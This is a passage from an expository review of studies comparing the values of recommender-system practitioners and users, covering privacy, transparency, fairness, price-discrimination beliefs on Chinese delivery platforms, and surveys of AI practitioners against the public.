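Several users objected to this profiling. Most considered income more private than age or a phone number, and the algorithm researcher feared that a system that knew their income would deliberately recommend something expensive. Other users welcomed profiling and wanted it to be more accurate. Some accepted it as long as the system didn't display its conclusions, because they didn't want to see themselves labeled.

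Chen and colleagues describe users' concern about privacy as polarised, but some people were on both sides. The algorithm researcher and one of the students worried little about privacy on a shopping app, yet both disliked being profiled. As in Friedman's work, people's answers depended on which practice was being discussed.

Practitioners regarded such inferences as a normal part of recommending, so their conflict with users is real and better anonymisation would not resolve it. Since only some users object, the platform could resolve it by letting each person switch off particular inferences.

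Users also feared that companies were trading their data. A software engineer called this "terrifying" and suspected a conspiracy among large firms. The users who raised this concern had noticed data sharing only on other platforms, and the interviews can't establish whether this platform also shared data.

After one student left a bad review, the shopkeeper phoned repeatedly and threatened the student to get it withdrawn. The shopkeeper also knew where the student was. A delivery service has to handle addresses, but it can limit who sees them and for how long. The platform already masked phone numbers on receipts and routed calls through intermediary numbers, which reassured several users. The recommender played no part in the threats, but the student had no reason to separate it from the rest of the app.

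### Transparency

Practitioners saw three obstacles to explaining the system. Simpler models would be easier to understand but less accurate, competitors could exploit whatever the company disclosed, and a full account of matching, ranking and re-ranking would burden users who only want to order lunch. As a first step, they had attached short phrases to the recommended shops, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". One engineer hoped explanations would make people more likely to trust the results and place an order.

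Many users had never noticed these phrases, and those who did notice them found them uninformative. A phrase like this could describe almost any decent restaurant, so it doesn't explain why the system chose this one for this person.

Most users agreed that the system was opaque but were not very bothered, because a disappointing meal is a small loss. They cared more about which personal data it used than about how the algorithm worked. The algorithm researcher wanted an explanation mainly when a recommendation went badly wrong, to know whether the mistake came from a poor system or was made deliberately for profit.

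Chen and colleagues conclude that practitioners aim for general transparency across the whole process, whereas users want the right amount at the right moment. This describes the practitioners' ambitions better than what they had built. The phrases failed because they explained nothing, and a more specific one ("near your office, and you often order noodles") would probably have pleased both groups. The question about profit is harder to answer with better explanations, because a company that had promoted a bad restaurant for money would have little reason to admit it.

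### Fairness

Practitioners described two kinds of fairness. Fairness between users means everyone gets information of the same quality. For example, a software architect thought it unfair to recommend low-quality shops to people who are bad at spotting them. Fairness between merchants means shops of similar quality get similar exposure.

The practitioners worried most about the "long tail", the large number of shops outside the popular few. A recommender optimized only for accuracy may give most of its recommendations to well-known shops, and the others may eventually leave the platform. The practitioners tried to give lesser-known shops more chances while still matching them with suitable customers. They often gave business reasons for this, and one product manager said fairness affected the platform's survival.

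Users thought first about money. They wanted to pay the same price as everyone else for the same item, and they wanted merchants to earn a high position through quality, not advertising fees. Both groups held almost the same principle about merchants, that equally good shops deserve equal exposure, but practitioners blamed violations of it on popularity, while users blamed paid promotion. None of the practitioners' remarks on fairness that Chen and colleagues quote deals with paid promotion.

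The practitioners' remedy may even have made users more suspicious. Suppose the platform gives a little-known dumpling shop extra exposure to be fair to its owner. A customer who has never heard of the shop and doesn't want dumplings sees it near the top. To that customer, it looks the same as a paid placement. One user, a designer, said that whenever a new store appeared, they felt it must be paying a lot of money.

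Customers can't easily compare their recommendation lists, and practitioners lacked an established metric, so neither group had a good way to judge whether recommendations were fair between users.

### What users believed about prices and paid positions

Without an official explanation, people form their own from what they observe and hear from others. Researchers call these "folk theories". The most common one in the interviews was that the platform raises prices for regular customers, a practice known in Chinese as *shashu*, or "killing the regulars". A hardware engineer suspected that iPhone owners sometimes paid more for the same item. The algorithm researcher called such pricing "common sense" but had never directly observed it on this platform.

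Four months before the interviews, which took place in the spring of 2021, a post accused Meituan of charging paying members twice as much for delivery as non-members. Han (2020), in *Trending in China*, reported that the accusation's hashtag had drawn about 580 million views on the social network Weibo. Meituan denied the accusation and attributed any differences in fees to its data on customers' locations (Zhang, 2020, *China’s Top Takeaway Meituan Denies Charging Members More, Blames Database*). The people interviewed had probably heard the accusation, whether or not it was true.

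The belief was common. In a small preliminary test for *The Impact of Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Consumers' Perceived Betrayal*, 30 people listed the platforms they thought had charged them more as repeat customers. Eleven named Meituan, more than named any other app. But these answers show only what people believed, and a customer who sees only their own price may easily be wrong about the reason for it.

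Lawsuits show how hard it is to find out whether a platform sets different prices for different users. *Investigation and Empirical Analysis of Personal Information Collected by Digital Business Platforms* (Chen and Wang, 2023) describes a case against Meituan's operator. The plaintiff and a colleague ordered the same meal from the same restaurant to the same address on the same day, and the plaintiff paid 1 yuan more for delivery. But they ordered at different times, and delivery fees can change with demand. Asia Financial reports that a consumer who sued a food delivery platform over such pricing lost twice because evidence was difficult to produce.

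A customer of the travel site Trip.com won a court case in 2021 after paying nearly 2,900 yuan for a hotel room that was priced at just under 1,400 yuan on the hotel's invoice. According to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026), many people cite the ruling as the first by a Chinese court to recognise this kind of price discrimination. The ruling makes the general suspicion more reasonable, but it is not evidence about the platform that Chen and colleagues studied.

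Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, gave Sixth Tone a different account of the practice. Guo said that platforms mostly charge everyone the same price for the same item, but recommend items that match what they think each customer will pay. Two friends who compared the price of the same noodles would then find no difference, but one would see mostly 25-yuan meals and the other mostly 60-yuan meals.

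Guo is only one person, and also shares tips for outwitting algorithms on social media, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But it shows how both sides could be sincere. An engineer could truthfully deny that the platform charges regulars more, and point out that people who buy expensive meals tend to click on expensive restaurants. Showing them more of those restaurants is accurate by the engineer's metrics, but it is exploitation to the user who feared that the system would use their income to sell them something expensive. A court or a screenshot couldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the recommender is for.

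In January 2026, Chinese regulators announced a ban on using customer profiles to charge people different prices. Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026) describes further rules that took effect that April. Guo expected platforms to respond by keeping listed prices equal and giving new customers bigger coupons.

The other folk theory, that merchants pay for exposure, has firmer support. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports 51.9 billion yuan in revenue from online marketing services, about 14% of the company's total. 杨, 郑 and 吕 (2025) interviewed the owner of a Beijing noodle shop for *内卷式竞争没有赢家 外卖补贴大战敲响ESG警钟*, an article in a Chinese financial newspaper. The owner paid 50 yuan a day for promotion on Meituan, and more when exposure was high, and said that shops that stayed out of the platforms' discount campaigns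 got no traffic or exposure.

On at least one large platform of this type, merchants pay to promote themselves, but a customer can't tell from this how much the payments change a particular list. A professor in the study was convinced that bidding counted for "an unreasonable proportion" of the ranking, because some really good shops never appeared. Those shops might equally have been too far away or have dropped out at the matching stage. Checking would require comparing the lists with and without the payments, which only the company can do.

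### Trustworthiness, averages and worst cases

The practitioners described several measures to earn users' trust. One team checked merchants' qualifications and the quality of their goods, and another looked for fraudulent reviews. The recommender used the number of reviews and the average rating to filter out poor shops.

Users trusted the platform mainly because it was large and had good services, but bad experiences weakened this trust. The counsellor found that a set meal costing 25 yuan in the restaurant cost 35 yuan in the app, without the drink, and decided never to order there. Others had come across dirty food or shops that imitated well-known brands. Many distrusted glowing reviews because some shopkeepers offer a bottle of water or a kebab in return for one. Any such reviews that the fraud team misses also raise the shop's average rating, which the recommender uses as a sign of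 quality.

Later events suggest that the worry about unvetted shops was reasonable. In April 2026, Chinese regulators fined seven platforms, including Meituan, a total of 3.6 billion yuan over "ghost" food vendors, which use fake or borrowed licences and false addresses. Investigators found 67,604 such vendors (Zhang, 2026, *‘Ghost Shops’ Land Pinduoduo, Other Chinese E-Commerce Giants With Over USD500 Million*). In one case, a customer paid 252 yuan for a cake, and the vendor passed the order to the lowest-bidding baker, who bid 80 yuan.

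The investigators also found that all seven platforms had signed agreements with the sites where vendors auctioned off these orders, and that the platforms knew or should have known the practice was illegal. Better filters alone would not have stopped the practice, because the platforms' business arrangements helped it continue. The findings came five years after the interviews and can't confirm any particular user's story.

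Chen and colleagues explain the gap over trust with Liebig's law of the minimum, often illustrated by a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave. Users likewise judged the recommender by its worst failures, while practitioners paid more attention to overall or average performance.

The invented example below shows how an average can hide such a failure. A customer likes two of the five shops in each list. The numbers are the ratings, from −10 to +5, that the customer would give each shop if asked.

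| Position | List A | Rating | List B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noodles | +5 | Noodles | +5 |
| 2 | Salad | 0 | Salad | 0 |
| 3 | Dumplings | +5 | Dumplings | +5 |
| 4 | Pizza | 0 | Pizza | 0 |
| 5 | Coffee | 0 | Shop that once made the customer ill | −10 |

AUC doesn't measure how strongly a customer dislikes a shop, so both lists score 5/6. The customer orders when shown List A, but loses their appetite and closes the app when shown List B.

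Asking for ratings would reveal the difference, since List A averages 2 and List B averages 0. But suppose the customer sees List B once in every hundred visits and List A the rest. The average over all visits is then 1.98, compared with 2 for a system that never shows List B. An engineer might not notice a 1% drop, even though the worst item has gone from one the customer ignores to one that disgusts them.

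Other researchers have questioned averages too. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) proposes judging systems by their worst cases across a population of users, and *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) points out that it also matters who gets the bad results. If a hundred customers each see List B once, most may forgive it, but if one customer sees it a hundred times, the app is useless to that person even though the average is the same.

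Judging a recommender only by its worst item also encourages repetition, because the safest way to avoid a terrible suggestion is to repeat what the customer has already ordered. Bored users complained about this repetition. A platform could reduce the conflict by treating some failures, such as recommending unhygienic shops, as unacceptable while accepting that customers will dislike some unfamiliar dishes.

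### Engineers and product managers

The practitioners differed among themselves on fairness and privacy. On fairness, algorithm engineers concentrated on measurable quantities, such as the exposure of lesser-known shops, while product managers talked about balancing fairness to merchants, fairness to users and the platform's own targets. On privacy, engineers stressed removing confidential details from the data, whereas a product manager said the company didn't need to collect much sensitive background information.

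Each approach reflects the practitioner's job. An engineer who receives a table of customer data can remove the names but may have no say over why the company gathered it. Chen and colleagues note that product managers break down some of the objectives the system optimises, so an engineer's preference for exposure that can be counted may come from a target someone else set. This suggests roles within the company shape what practitioners say about values, although the study included only two product managers and can't show whether others would agree with them.

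### Proposed remedies

Chen and colleagues recommend involving users early in design and developing metrics that better reflect users' experience. They also want companies to repeat user studies periodically, because policies and targets change as a platform grows. The product managers already ran such studies for particular problems. With more regular studies, they might have learned sooner that people ignored the explanations or found varied lists messy.

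They also call for longer studies. Most research on how long people have used a system concentrates on newcomers, about whom the system has little data. The interviews revealed the opposite problem among people who had used the app so long that it had nothing new to show them. The researchers acknowledge that limited datasets, limited computing power and competition between platforms make long studies difficult. Competition may be the hardest obstacle, because a company that waits a year for results risks losing customers to a rival.

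Another proposal is to balance values better, for instance by trading some accuracy for fairness, but Chen and colleagues do not give a rule for deciding how much accuracy to trade. They point out that fitting the evaluation to each user could conflict with treating everyone equally.

Finally, they suggest that practitioners explain their efforts to the public in plain words. This would help correct misunderstandings. A customer might be glad to learn, for example, that the app hides their phone number from shops. But it would not help with paid promotion, which users dislike because they understand it. A company that advertised its commitment to fairness while selling exposure might lose more trust than it gained. Chen and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

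### Who took part, and what they were not asked

All the participants came from one country and talked about one kind of service. Chen and colleagues argue that many of their findings apply elsewhere because other recommenders work in similar ways, but they accept that some may not. Users' relaxed attitude to transparency is a likely exception. Several said they were relaxed because little was at stake, and they might feel differently about a system that recommended news or jobs.

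The users were between 20 and 40, which the researchers describe as the platforms' main age range, and 15 of the 20 were in the age groups up to 30. Seven were students. Five had technical jobs, including an algorithm engineer and the algorithm researcher, whose remarks are among the most prominent in the study. For example, the evidence that users want explanations when something goes wrong comes largely from that researcher. Someone who builds algorithms for a living may be more likely than other customers to ask whether an error was deliberate.

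Twenty interviews can show that a concern exists, but not how many customers share it. The researchers recruited participants through flyers, posts to their contacts on the messaging app WeChat, and WeChat groups about these platforms, so people with little interest in the subject may be missing.

Some of the researchers already worked with practitioners at such platforms, which made them easier to reach. Outsiders might not have got these interviews. But an engineer speaking to a company's research partners has reason to present its work favourably, and the researchers report no check of engineers' accounts against code or internal records, or of users' accounts against order histories.

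The study includes no merchants, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) argues that evaluations should consider everyone involved in a recommender, and merchants would also have had useful information here. The owner of the noodle shop in Beijing knew what promotion cost, while the users could only guess. Merchants might also have disagreed with both the engineers and the users about fairness. A new restaurant with no reviews can't yet show that it is as good as its neighbours, so its owner may see paying for exposure as the only way to attract its first customers.

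The researchers dropped two values, controllability and autonomy, because interviewees gave them little attention. That reason is doubtful, because people often can't name a value that matters to them. Several complaints that the researchers filed under other headings sound like complaints about autonomy or control. One user said that personalisation "traps me in a boring circle", and another felt that profiling was "beyond our control". Users who blocked the app's access to their data were already exercising control. If the researchers had asked whether people wanted a button to reset their recommendations, they might have kept both values.

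The interviews with practitioners also concentrated on their work. Engineers and product managers order food too, so the researchers could have asked the same ten people what they want from the app as customers. If the practitioners had asked for novelty and complained about paid promotion like other users, the gap would be more likely to come from their profession or employer than from their own values.

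## Interviews and fieldwork inside technology companies

The practitioners interviewed by Chen and colleagues all worked for one platform. Checking whether their answers are typical would require interviewing staff at other companies, most of which give researchers little access. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2020) write in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that interviews and observation are hard to arrange for YouTube's recommender. They suggest studying it from outside, by reading engineers' papers and media interviews, examining the company's business model and legal obligations, and collecting the videos it recommends.

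Researchers depend on interviews and fieldwork to learn what engineers wanted to build but couldn't, because outside evidence reveals much less about this than about what a company built and how it justifies the result. They have arranged most of this access through personal contacts.

### Where fairness enters the work

Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommenders at seven large technology companies, each serving more than a billion customers a year. They recruited interviewees through social media, direct emails and referrals, and held the interviews over three weeks in 2022. They asked interviewees not to share confidential information such as revenue, and offered to take notes instead of recording because some interviewees worried about revealing it by accident. As a result, the study can't show how much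 income a fairer recommender would have cost, or what a company did when fairness and income conflicted.

The interviewees described similar workflows. In an invented example, engineers worry that their job advert recommender shows women fewer well-paid jobs. They first ask the legal and data teams for access to records, and the legal team tells them which information the model may not use, such as gender. The engineers also guess where the records might be unfair and write measures to check. One interviewee called these early measures "intuition-based", and people often reused them from previous projects.

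The engineers then build the model and test it offline, searching by hand for odd results. Next, the model goes into a live test. Every interviewee said their company had a separate fairness team, but that team usually comments on the model only at this stage. New data from users often reveals further problems. By the end of a typical project, the engineers have written more than five new fairness measures.

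Most interviewees could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's comments. One said they would normally just remove a single feature if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need "another broader discussion". Under this arrangement, engineers make the easy changes but have to weigh the more demanding ones against their other work.

### Why engineers do little about it

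All 11 interviewees spent at most 10% of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. Managers did not prioritize fairness when they judged a project's results. One engineer wanted more time for fairness but accepted the split because improving the "important" metrics had more impact.

Fairness work is difficult even for engineers who have time for it. Most published fairness metrics compare a few groups, such as men and women, while a global platform may have thousands. If it divides its users into 12 regions, 6 age bands, 3 genders and 20 languages, it has 4,320 combinations, and many of them will contain too few people to measure reliably. Half of the interviewees also had trouble reusing fairness metrics from earlier projects at their own companies, because nobody had documented them properly. One interviewee was afraid to try methods from academic research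 on a live system, since a large drop in performance would be "a disaster".

Fairness teams sometimes made things harder by using terms from psychology and communication that engineers didn't know, and some of their comments referred to outdated designs. Interviewees much preferred dealing with the legal team, which got involved early and gave clear answers, including what one interviewee called "a clear 'no'."

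The engineers follow the lawyers' instructions but use their discretion about the fairness team's advice. This contrast is some of the best evidence in the study because it compares the same people, with the same personal values, in two situations. The lawyers' greater authority and clearer instructions probably explain much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because leaving out a forbidden piece of data is often easier than making a model treat thousands of groups alike.

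All the interviewees said they cared about fairness. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to an interview about fairness probably care more about it than their coworkers do, and that some may have wanted to make a good impression.

The study did not include users, so it can't show that they wanted more fairness than they got. In some cases, they may want less. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which people often preferred gender-biased recommendations to less biased ones, even when they knew about the bias. An engineer who corrects such a bias may be acting on a value that many users don't share, or at least don't apply to their own recommendations.

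### Choosing a fairness metric at Spotify

Practitioners struggle even when someone sets time aside for them, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023), in *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems*, collected metrics from 24 research papers, arranged them in a decision tree, and watched practitioners try to use it in 15 interviews. Each practitioner started with a possible harm and answered questions about whether it affects users or the people who supply the content, whether it affects individuals or groups, and whether the problem is how often something appears or how high it ranks. The answers led to a set of suitable metrics.

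Smith's dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), which includes this study, identifies the company as Spotify. Smith was then an intern on a team there that studied the effects of algorithms, and interviewees introduced Smith to other colleagues. Smith took notes and made no recordings, to protect the interviewees' privacy. The internship gave Smith access to people working on the product, but it also meant that interviewees were discussing their employer's possible harms with a colleague.

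Many practitioners got stuck on the first question. One worried that recommendations reinforced stereotypes about countries. They first thought of the users who would see the stereotypes, then realised that musicians from those countries might be harmed just as much.

One practitioner wanted to know whether a recommender system gave little-known artists too few recommendations, and found two reasonable ways to measure it. The practitioner could compare a group's share of recommendations with a target set by the company, or with the share of another group of little-known artists. Suppose the target is 10% and both groups receive 8% (the numbers are invented). The practitioner could honestly report either that the first group gets too few recommendations or that the two groups are treated equally.

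When practitioners didn't know which metric to choose, some took the easiest one. One picked a metric based on "utility" because the business already used that word, so a product manager would be more likely to approve it. This is a small example of a company's goals shaping how its staff measure a value without anyone ordering them to. Other mistakes had nothing to do with incentives. Four practitioners said choosing between individual and group fairness was one of the easiest steps, but all four chose the option that fitted their problem less well.

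Responsibility for choosing metrics was also unclear. An engineer said that the choice was partly "a product decision" and would have taken it to a product manager. Another practitioner agreed that product managers should be involved, but said that at a previous workplace, whichever engineer wrote the code had ended up deciding. Similarly, NPO's developers did not think it was their job to define pluriformity.

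For a later study in the dissertation, Smith interviewed 21 specialists in fairness or recommender systems, 11 of them from industry. They said they had to fit in with product teams' priorities, lacked power or support, and chose the kind of evaluation that managers were likely to back. Several also doubted that users would notice the result. One asked whether a 0.01% improvement in a metric made any difference to real people. Another suggested aiming for the smallest change that users could perceive.

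A third specialist objected that feeling fairly treated is a matter of user satisfaction and "not the same thing as fairness". The objection has some merit, since users see only their own lists and an absence of complaints would not prove that a recommender serves women as well as it serves men. But a company that ignored users' impressions altogether could spend years improving a fairness metric that meant nothing to users.

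Smith also studied Kiva, a website where users lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva's mission is financial inclusion, which favours borrowers who would otherwise struggle to get a loan. Some users instead choose borrowers whose stories appeal to them or who seem likely to repay. Several staff worried that promoting neglected loans too heavily would threaten the site's survival. The staff were trying to serve financial inclusion, which some users ranked lower, and this difference had little to do with getting more clicks.

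### What news publishers measure

News organisations employ editors as well as engineers, so they are a good place to see whether people with different training want different things from a recommender. *It's (Not) All About That CTR* (Vandenbroucke and Smets, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 professionals at two commercial news publishers. The interviewees favoured different measures depending on whether they approached the recommender from a journalistic, commercial or technical point of view. These measures concerned reach (how many people see an article), engagement, conversion (how many readers become subscribers) or retention (how many stay). But the publishers often judged their recommenders only by short-term measures such as the click-through rate (CTR).

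An article about a city's budget might get few clicks but persuade several readers to subscribe. It would do badly on click-through rate and well on conversion, but neither measures whether readers now understand how the city spends their taxes. Clicks have the practical advantage of arriving within hours. If staff disagree about what to measure and the publisher still relies on clicks, the click-through rate is a poor guide to what its "designers" value.

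*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) found the same reliance on quick results in interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations. The researchers recruited interviewees through their research network, LinkedIn and referrals. The organisations include the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. To protect the interviewees, the researchers do not reveal who works where, so readers can't tell whether a remark came from a public broadcaster or a company that sells subscriptions.

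One product manager or owner said the team's biggest problem was that it wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform but could measure only fairly short-term results, "like clicks and plays". This person was unhappy with the metric, but keeping people on the platform was still the organisation's goal, and a reader may not want to stay on a news site for longer.

The news staff did act on other values when editors turned them into rules. Twelve of the 15 interviewees mentioned such "business rules". One organisation removes political programmes from lists that begin "if you liked", because it doesn't want to promote a political persuasion. At another, the recommender linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors said the pairing might be inappropriate. Engineers found a value easier to act on when someone with authority had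 stated it precisely, as with the legal teams at the large technology companies.

Two of the nine organisations did not personalise news. One had tried it for six months and stopped, partly because it believed every reader should get the same treatment. An employee of the other said the organisation did not want to collect much personal data. These decisions show that a publisher can put its values ahead of a standard industry technique, although limited staff and money also played a part.

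### Who speaks for the reader

None of the nine organisations used algorithms designed to explain recommendations, and several interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations. One engineer said that only one person, a student, had contacted the team about the recommender in the first year after launch. This is weak evidence, because readers who don't know that an explanation is possible are unlikely to ask for one. The engineer may still be right, since most of the users Chen and colleagues interviewed were not very concerned about how their recommender worked.

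One data scientist was wary of user control for a different reason. This person said that every news site had tried giving users full control over their recommendations and then dropped it, because control makes it harder for the publisher to push a story it considers important. A better metric would not resolve this conflict, because the publisher and the reader disagree over who chooses the news.

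Staff often speak for readers in these discussions. AI4Media's *Factsheet Industry workshop* (2023) describes a workshop where participants questioned how much say the audience should have in developing recommenders. Suggestions included having editors represent the audience's interests and holding focus groups, especially with marginalised people.

For *Balancing Needs and Values*, Van Es and Nguyen (2026) held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and technical staff at a leading Dutch news platform. They found a tendency to favour technical aims that matched immediate business goals, which they attribute to practical reasons, not to ill intent or an unwillingness to consider other values. For *Safeguarding the journalistic DNA*, Bastian and colleagues (2021) interviewed newspaper staff in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The journalists, data scientists and product managers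 mostly agreed that a news recommender must respect audience-centred values such as usability.

These findings make it less likely that engineers are indifferent to readers. But both studies asked staff what readers need without comparing their answers with readers' own, so agreement within a newsroom does not show that its staff are right about their audience.

### How music engineers came to see the user

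Fieldwork lasts longer than an interview, which takes about an hour and captures what someone thinks at the time. The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent years among the developers of music recommenders in the United States, interviewing them, attending their conferences and observing their work. Seaver describes this research in *Captivating Algorithms* (2019) and the book *Computing Taste* (2022).

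People rated items on early recommender systems, and developers judged a system by how accurately it predicted those ratings. In 2006, for example, Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could make its predictions of film ratings 10% more accurate. Developers who took this approach treated users as people with opinions that the system should match.

Streaming changed how companies judged recommendations, because they could now record what people played, what they skipped and when they came back. Seaver found that developers had begun to describe their purpose as "hooking" people, and that measures of whether users stayed, which Seaver calls "captivation metrics", had become more important. By these metrics, a listener who gives an album five stars but doesn't open the app again for a month is a worrying case, even though the same listener would have been a success by the older standard.

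Developers also sorted listeners by how much effort each listener would put into finding music. Many developers were enthusiasts themselves, but they were building for people who mostly just wanted something to listen to. The two groups cared about different things, and bonuses did not create that difference. The developers knew this and tried to design for listeners unlike themselves.

Developers came to see users differently after technology and business changed. This suggests a profession can adapt its idea of what users want to fit what companies can record and need to sell. This kind of fieldwork can't establish how much the technological and business changes each mattered.

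Seaver's access had limits as well. *Algorithms as Culture* (2017) describes access as something a researcher keeps negotiating, and recommends piecing together evidence from conference talks, casual conversations and off-the-record remarks. An anthropologist who stays for months can notice when a developer's jokes contradict the official account, but other researchers can't easily check such observations.

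### Different values or different rewards

This evidence could mean that engineers hold different values from users, or that they share users' values but work for employers who reward them for what they can measure. On the whole, the interviews support the second reading. Practitioners complained about their own metrics, and they acted on fairness, privacy and editorial standards when someone gave them clear instructions or when the change was easy to make.

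For *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) held focus groups about Monasterium.net, a non-commercial archive that hosts more than 685,000 documents, mainly medieval charters. They chose 25 experts connected to the archive, including five on the system side, such as developers, and five who use such material as researchers, teachers or students. All the groups wanted relevant recommendations that suited the context of the research, and participants across the groups strongly opposed ranking charters by popularity.

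Some differences remained. The system group wanted users to have explicit settings, while one researcher was happy to give feedback if the system seemed to learn from it. The designers therefore wanted to give users more control than at least one user had asked for, the opposite of what the data scientist at the news organisation described. This fits the idea that commercial pressure causes much of the gap elsewhere, but these were experts discussing proposals, and their jobs didn't depend on the outcome.

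A finding by Yan and colleagues counts against the second reading. The researchers asked practitioners about the small share of their time that went to fairness, and most said that more time could help but were neutral about having it. People who cared deeply about fairness and felt held back by their employer would presumably have wanted more time. These practitioners may have cared only mildly, or they may have become so used to the company's priorities that they came to share them.

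Engineers may also share users' values and be free to act on them, but misjudge what users want. The news staff who thought readers didn't care about explanations could be an example.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask engineers and users to try the same pairs of recommenders, spending a week with each recommender, and measure how often the engineers' choices matched those of most users. The engineers would make their choices in three ways, and their employer would not see their answers to the first two. Changing the rewards would not be enough, because engineers whose promotions depended on fairness would probably spend more time on it whether or not they cared about it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the gap.

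| Engineers' task | Different values | Mistaken beliefs about users | Same values, different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the version they would want as customers | Low agreement | High agreement | High agreement |
| Guess which version users prefer | High agreement | Low agreement | High agreement |
| Decide at work which version to launch | Low agreement | Low agreement | Low agreement |

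Real results would probably be less clear, since all three causes could operate at once. The engineers would also need to resemble the users in age, income and location, because otherwise a difference in taste might only reflect who gets hired as an engineer. Researchers could run the first two parts without a company's permission by recruiting engineers privately, as Yan and colleagues did. The third part would require access to real launch decisions and the metrics used to make them.

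## Surveys comparing AI practitioners with the public

To measure how widely AI practitioners and the public disagree, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked large numbers of both the same questions in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. The study covered AI systems in general and used a film recommender as one of four examples.

The researchers surveyed three groups in the United States. They recruited 743 members of the public, in a sample that matched the census on age, gender, race, region and household income. They also recruited 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI models, and 175 AI practitioners, meaning anyone whose work involves AI or machine learning. They then removed people who had failed more than one attention check, which left 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.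 This removed 31% of the public sample but only 20% of the practitioners, so the remaining public sample may match the census less closely.

### Three ways of asking

Each person first chose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems in general. The list came mainly from published AI ethics guidelines, with performance added because AI researchers prize it. Test participants did not understand "non-maleficence", so "safety" replaced it in the final list.

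People then rated seven of these values on a five-point scale, each for a particular system. One system predicts disease for a clinic, one screens loan applications for a bank, one matches adverts to web users, and one recommends films for a streaming company.

In the third task, participants judged which of two values should take priority in each of five conflicts. For example, the streaming company's developers realise that collecting less sensitive data may make their predictions less accurate, so they must prioritise either privacy or performance. Each person rated each value once and judged each conflict once, so comparing the film recommender with the bank means comparing different people's answers.

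### What the groups chose

In the public sample, 76% of people put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. If people had picked at random, about 42% would have chosen each value. AI practitioners spread their choices more evenly. They chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public.

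These answers don't fit the stereotype of engineers who care about little besides accuracy. But in the second task, AI practitioners rated most values, including fairness, lower than the public did. The two results are compatible because only the first task required people to rank the values. For example, an AI practitioner who rates fairness 3 out of 5 and safety 2 would rank fairness above safety. A member of the public who rates fairness 4 and safety 5 would rank fairness below safety, even though they rate fairness higher than the practitioner does.

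AI practitioners rated autonomy about as highly as the public did, so a greater reluctance to use the top of the rating scale could explain at most part of their lower ratings for other values.

In the third task, all three groups preferred privacy to performance for all four systems. They also put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency. The closest choice was between performance and fairness, with the public split almost evenly and AI practitioners leaning more towards fairness. Respondents as a whole preferred fairness for bank loans and adverts, but performance for films and medical predictions.

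The AI practitioners Jakesch and colleagues surveyed preferred privacy to accuracy, but the engineers Chen and colleagues interviewed regarded profiling customers as a normal part of recommending. The two studies can't be compared directly, because the engineers worked in a different country and a narrower field. Jakesch and colleagues also did not ask respondents what they had built. Still, if practitioners who prefer privacy go on to build systems that profile people, their personal preferences don't decide the design, and the gap may have another source.

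### The application and the group

Jakesch and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how each factor relates to a rating when the others stay the same. The table gives two of these estimates for each value, one comparing the film recommender with the bank's loan system and the other comparing AI practitioners with the public. "Not significant" means chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference of that size.

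| Value | Film recommender, compared with bank loans | AI practitioners, compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Safety | −0.09 | −0.057 |
| Performance | −0.12 | −0.052 (not significant) |
| Accountability | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | −0.057 |
| Transparency | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Autonomy | −0.036 (not significant) | 0.005 (not significant) |

The baseline ratings lie between 0.62 and 0.83, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, with each step on the five-point scale worth 0.25. If so, respondents rated the importance of fairness about three quarters of a step lower for films than for loans, while AI practitioners rated it less than a quarter of a step lower than the public did. In the model for accountability, a white man from the public sample would rate its importance at 0.82 for the bank, which is the baseline, and 0.64 for the film recommender. An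 otherwise similar AI practitioner would give 0.54 for the film recommender.

For five of the seven values, the application matters more than the group. For privacy the two effects are equal, and for autonomy neither is significant. This supports the guess that users of the Chinese platform were relaxed about transparency because they thought little was at stake. Americans likewise thought transparency mattered less for films than for loans.

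However, the result depends on which system the film recommender is compared with. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can do serious harm, so almost any entertainment product will seem low-stakes by comparison. The advertising system is a closer match, and the film recommender scores 0.08 lower than it on both fairness and transparency, and only 0.03 lower on privacy. Between two low-stakes systems, the application matters about as much as the respondent's group.

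The estimate for performance isn't significant, but that doesn't show that AI practitioners rate performance as highly as the public does. At −0.052, it is almost the same as the estimate for fairness, which is only just significant.

The model also assumes that AI practitioners differ from the public by the same amount for films as for loans, because it adds the effects together. The researchers charted the answers by group and system as well, but some of the bars are based on only 28 ratings, which gives a share of 50% a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. All the factors in the model combined account for only 7–15% of the variation in ratings, so knowing that someone works in AI tells you little about how that person will answer.

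### Gender, race, politics and training

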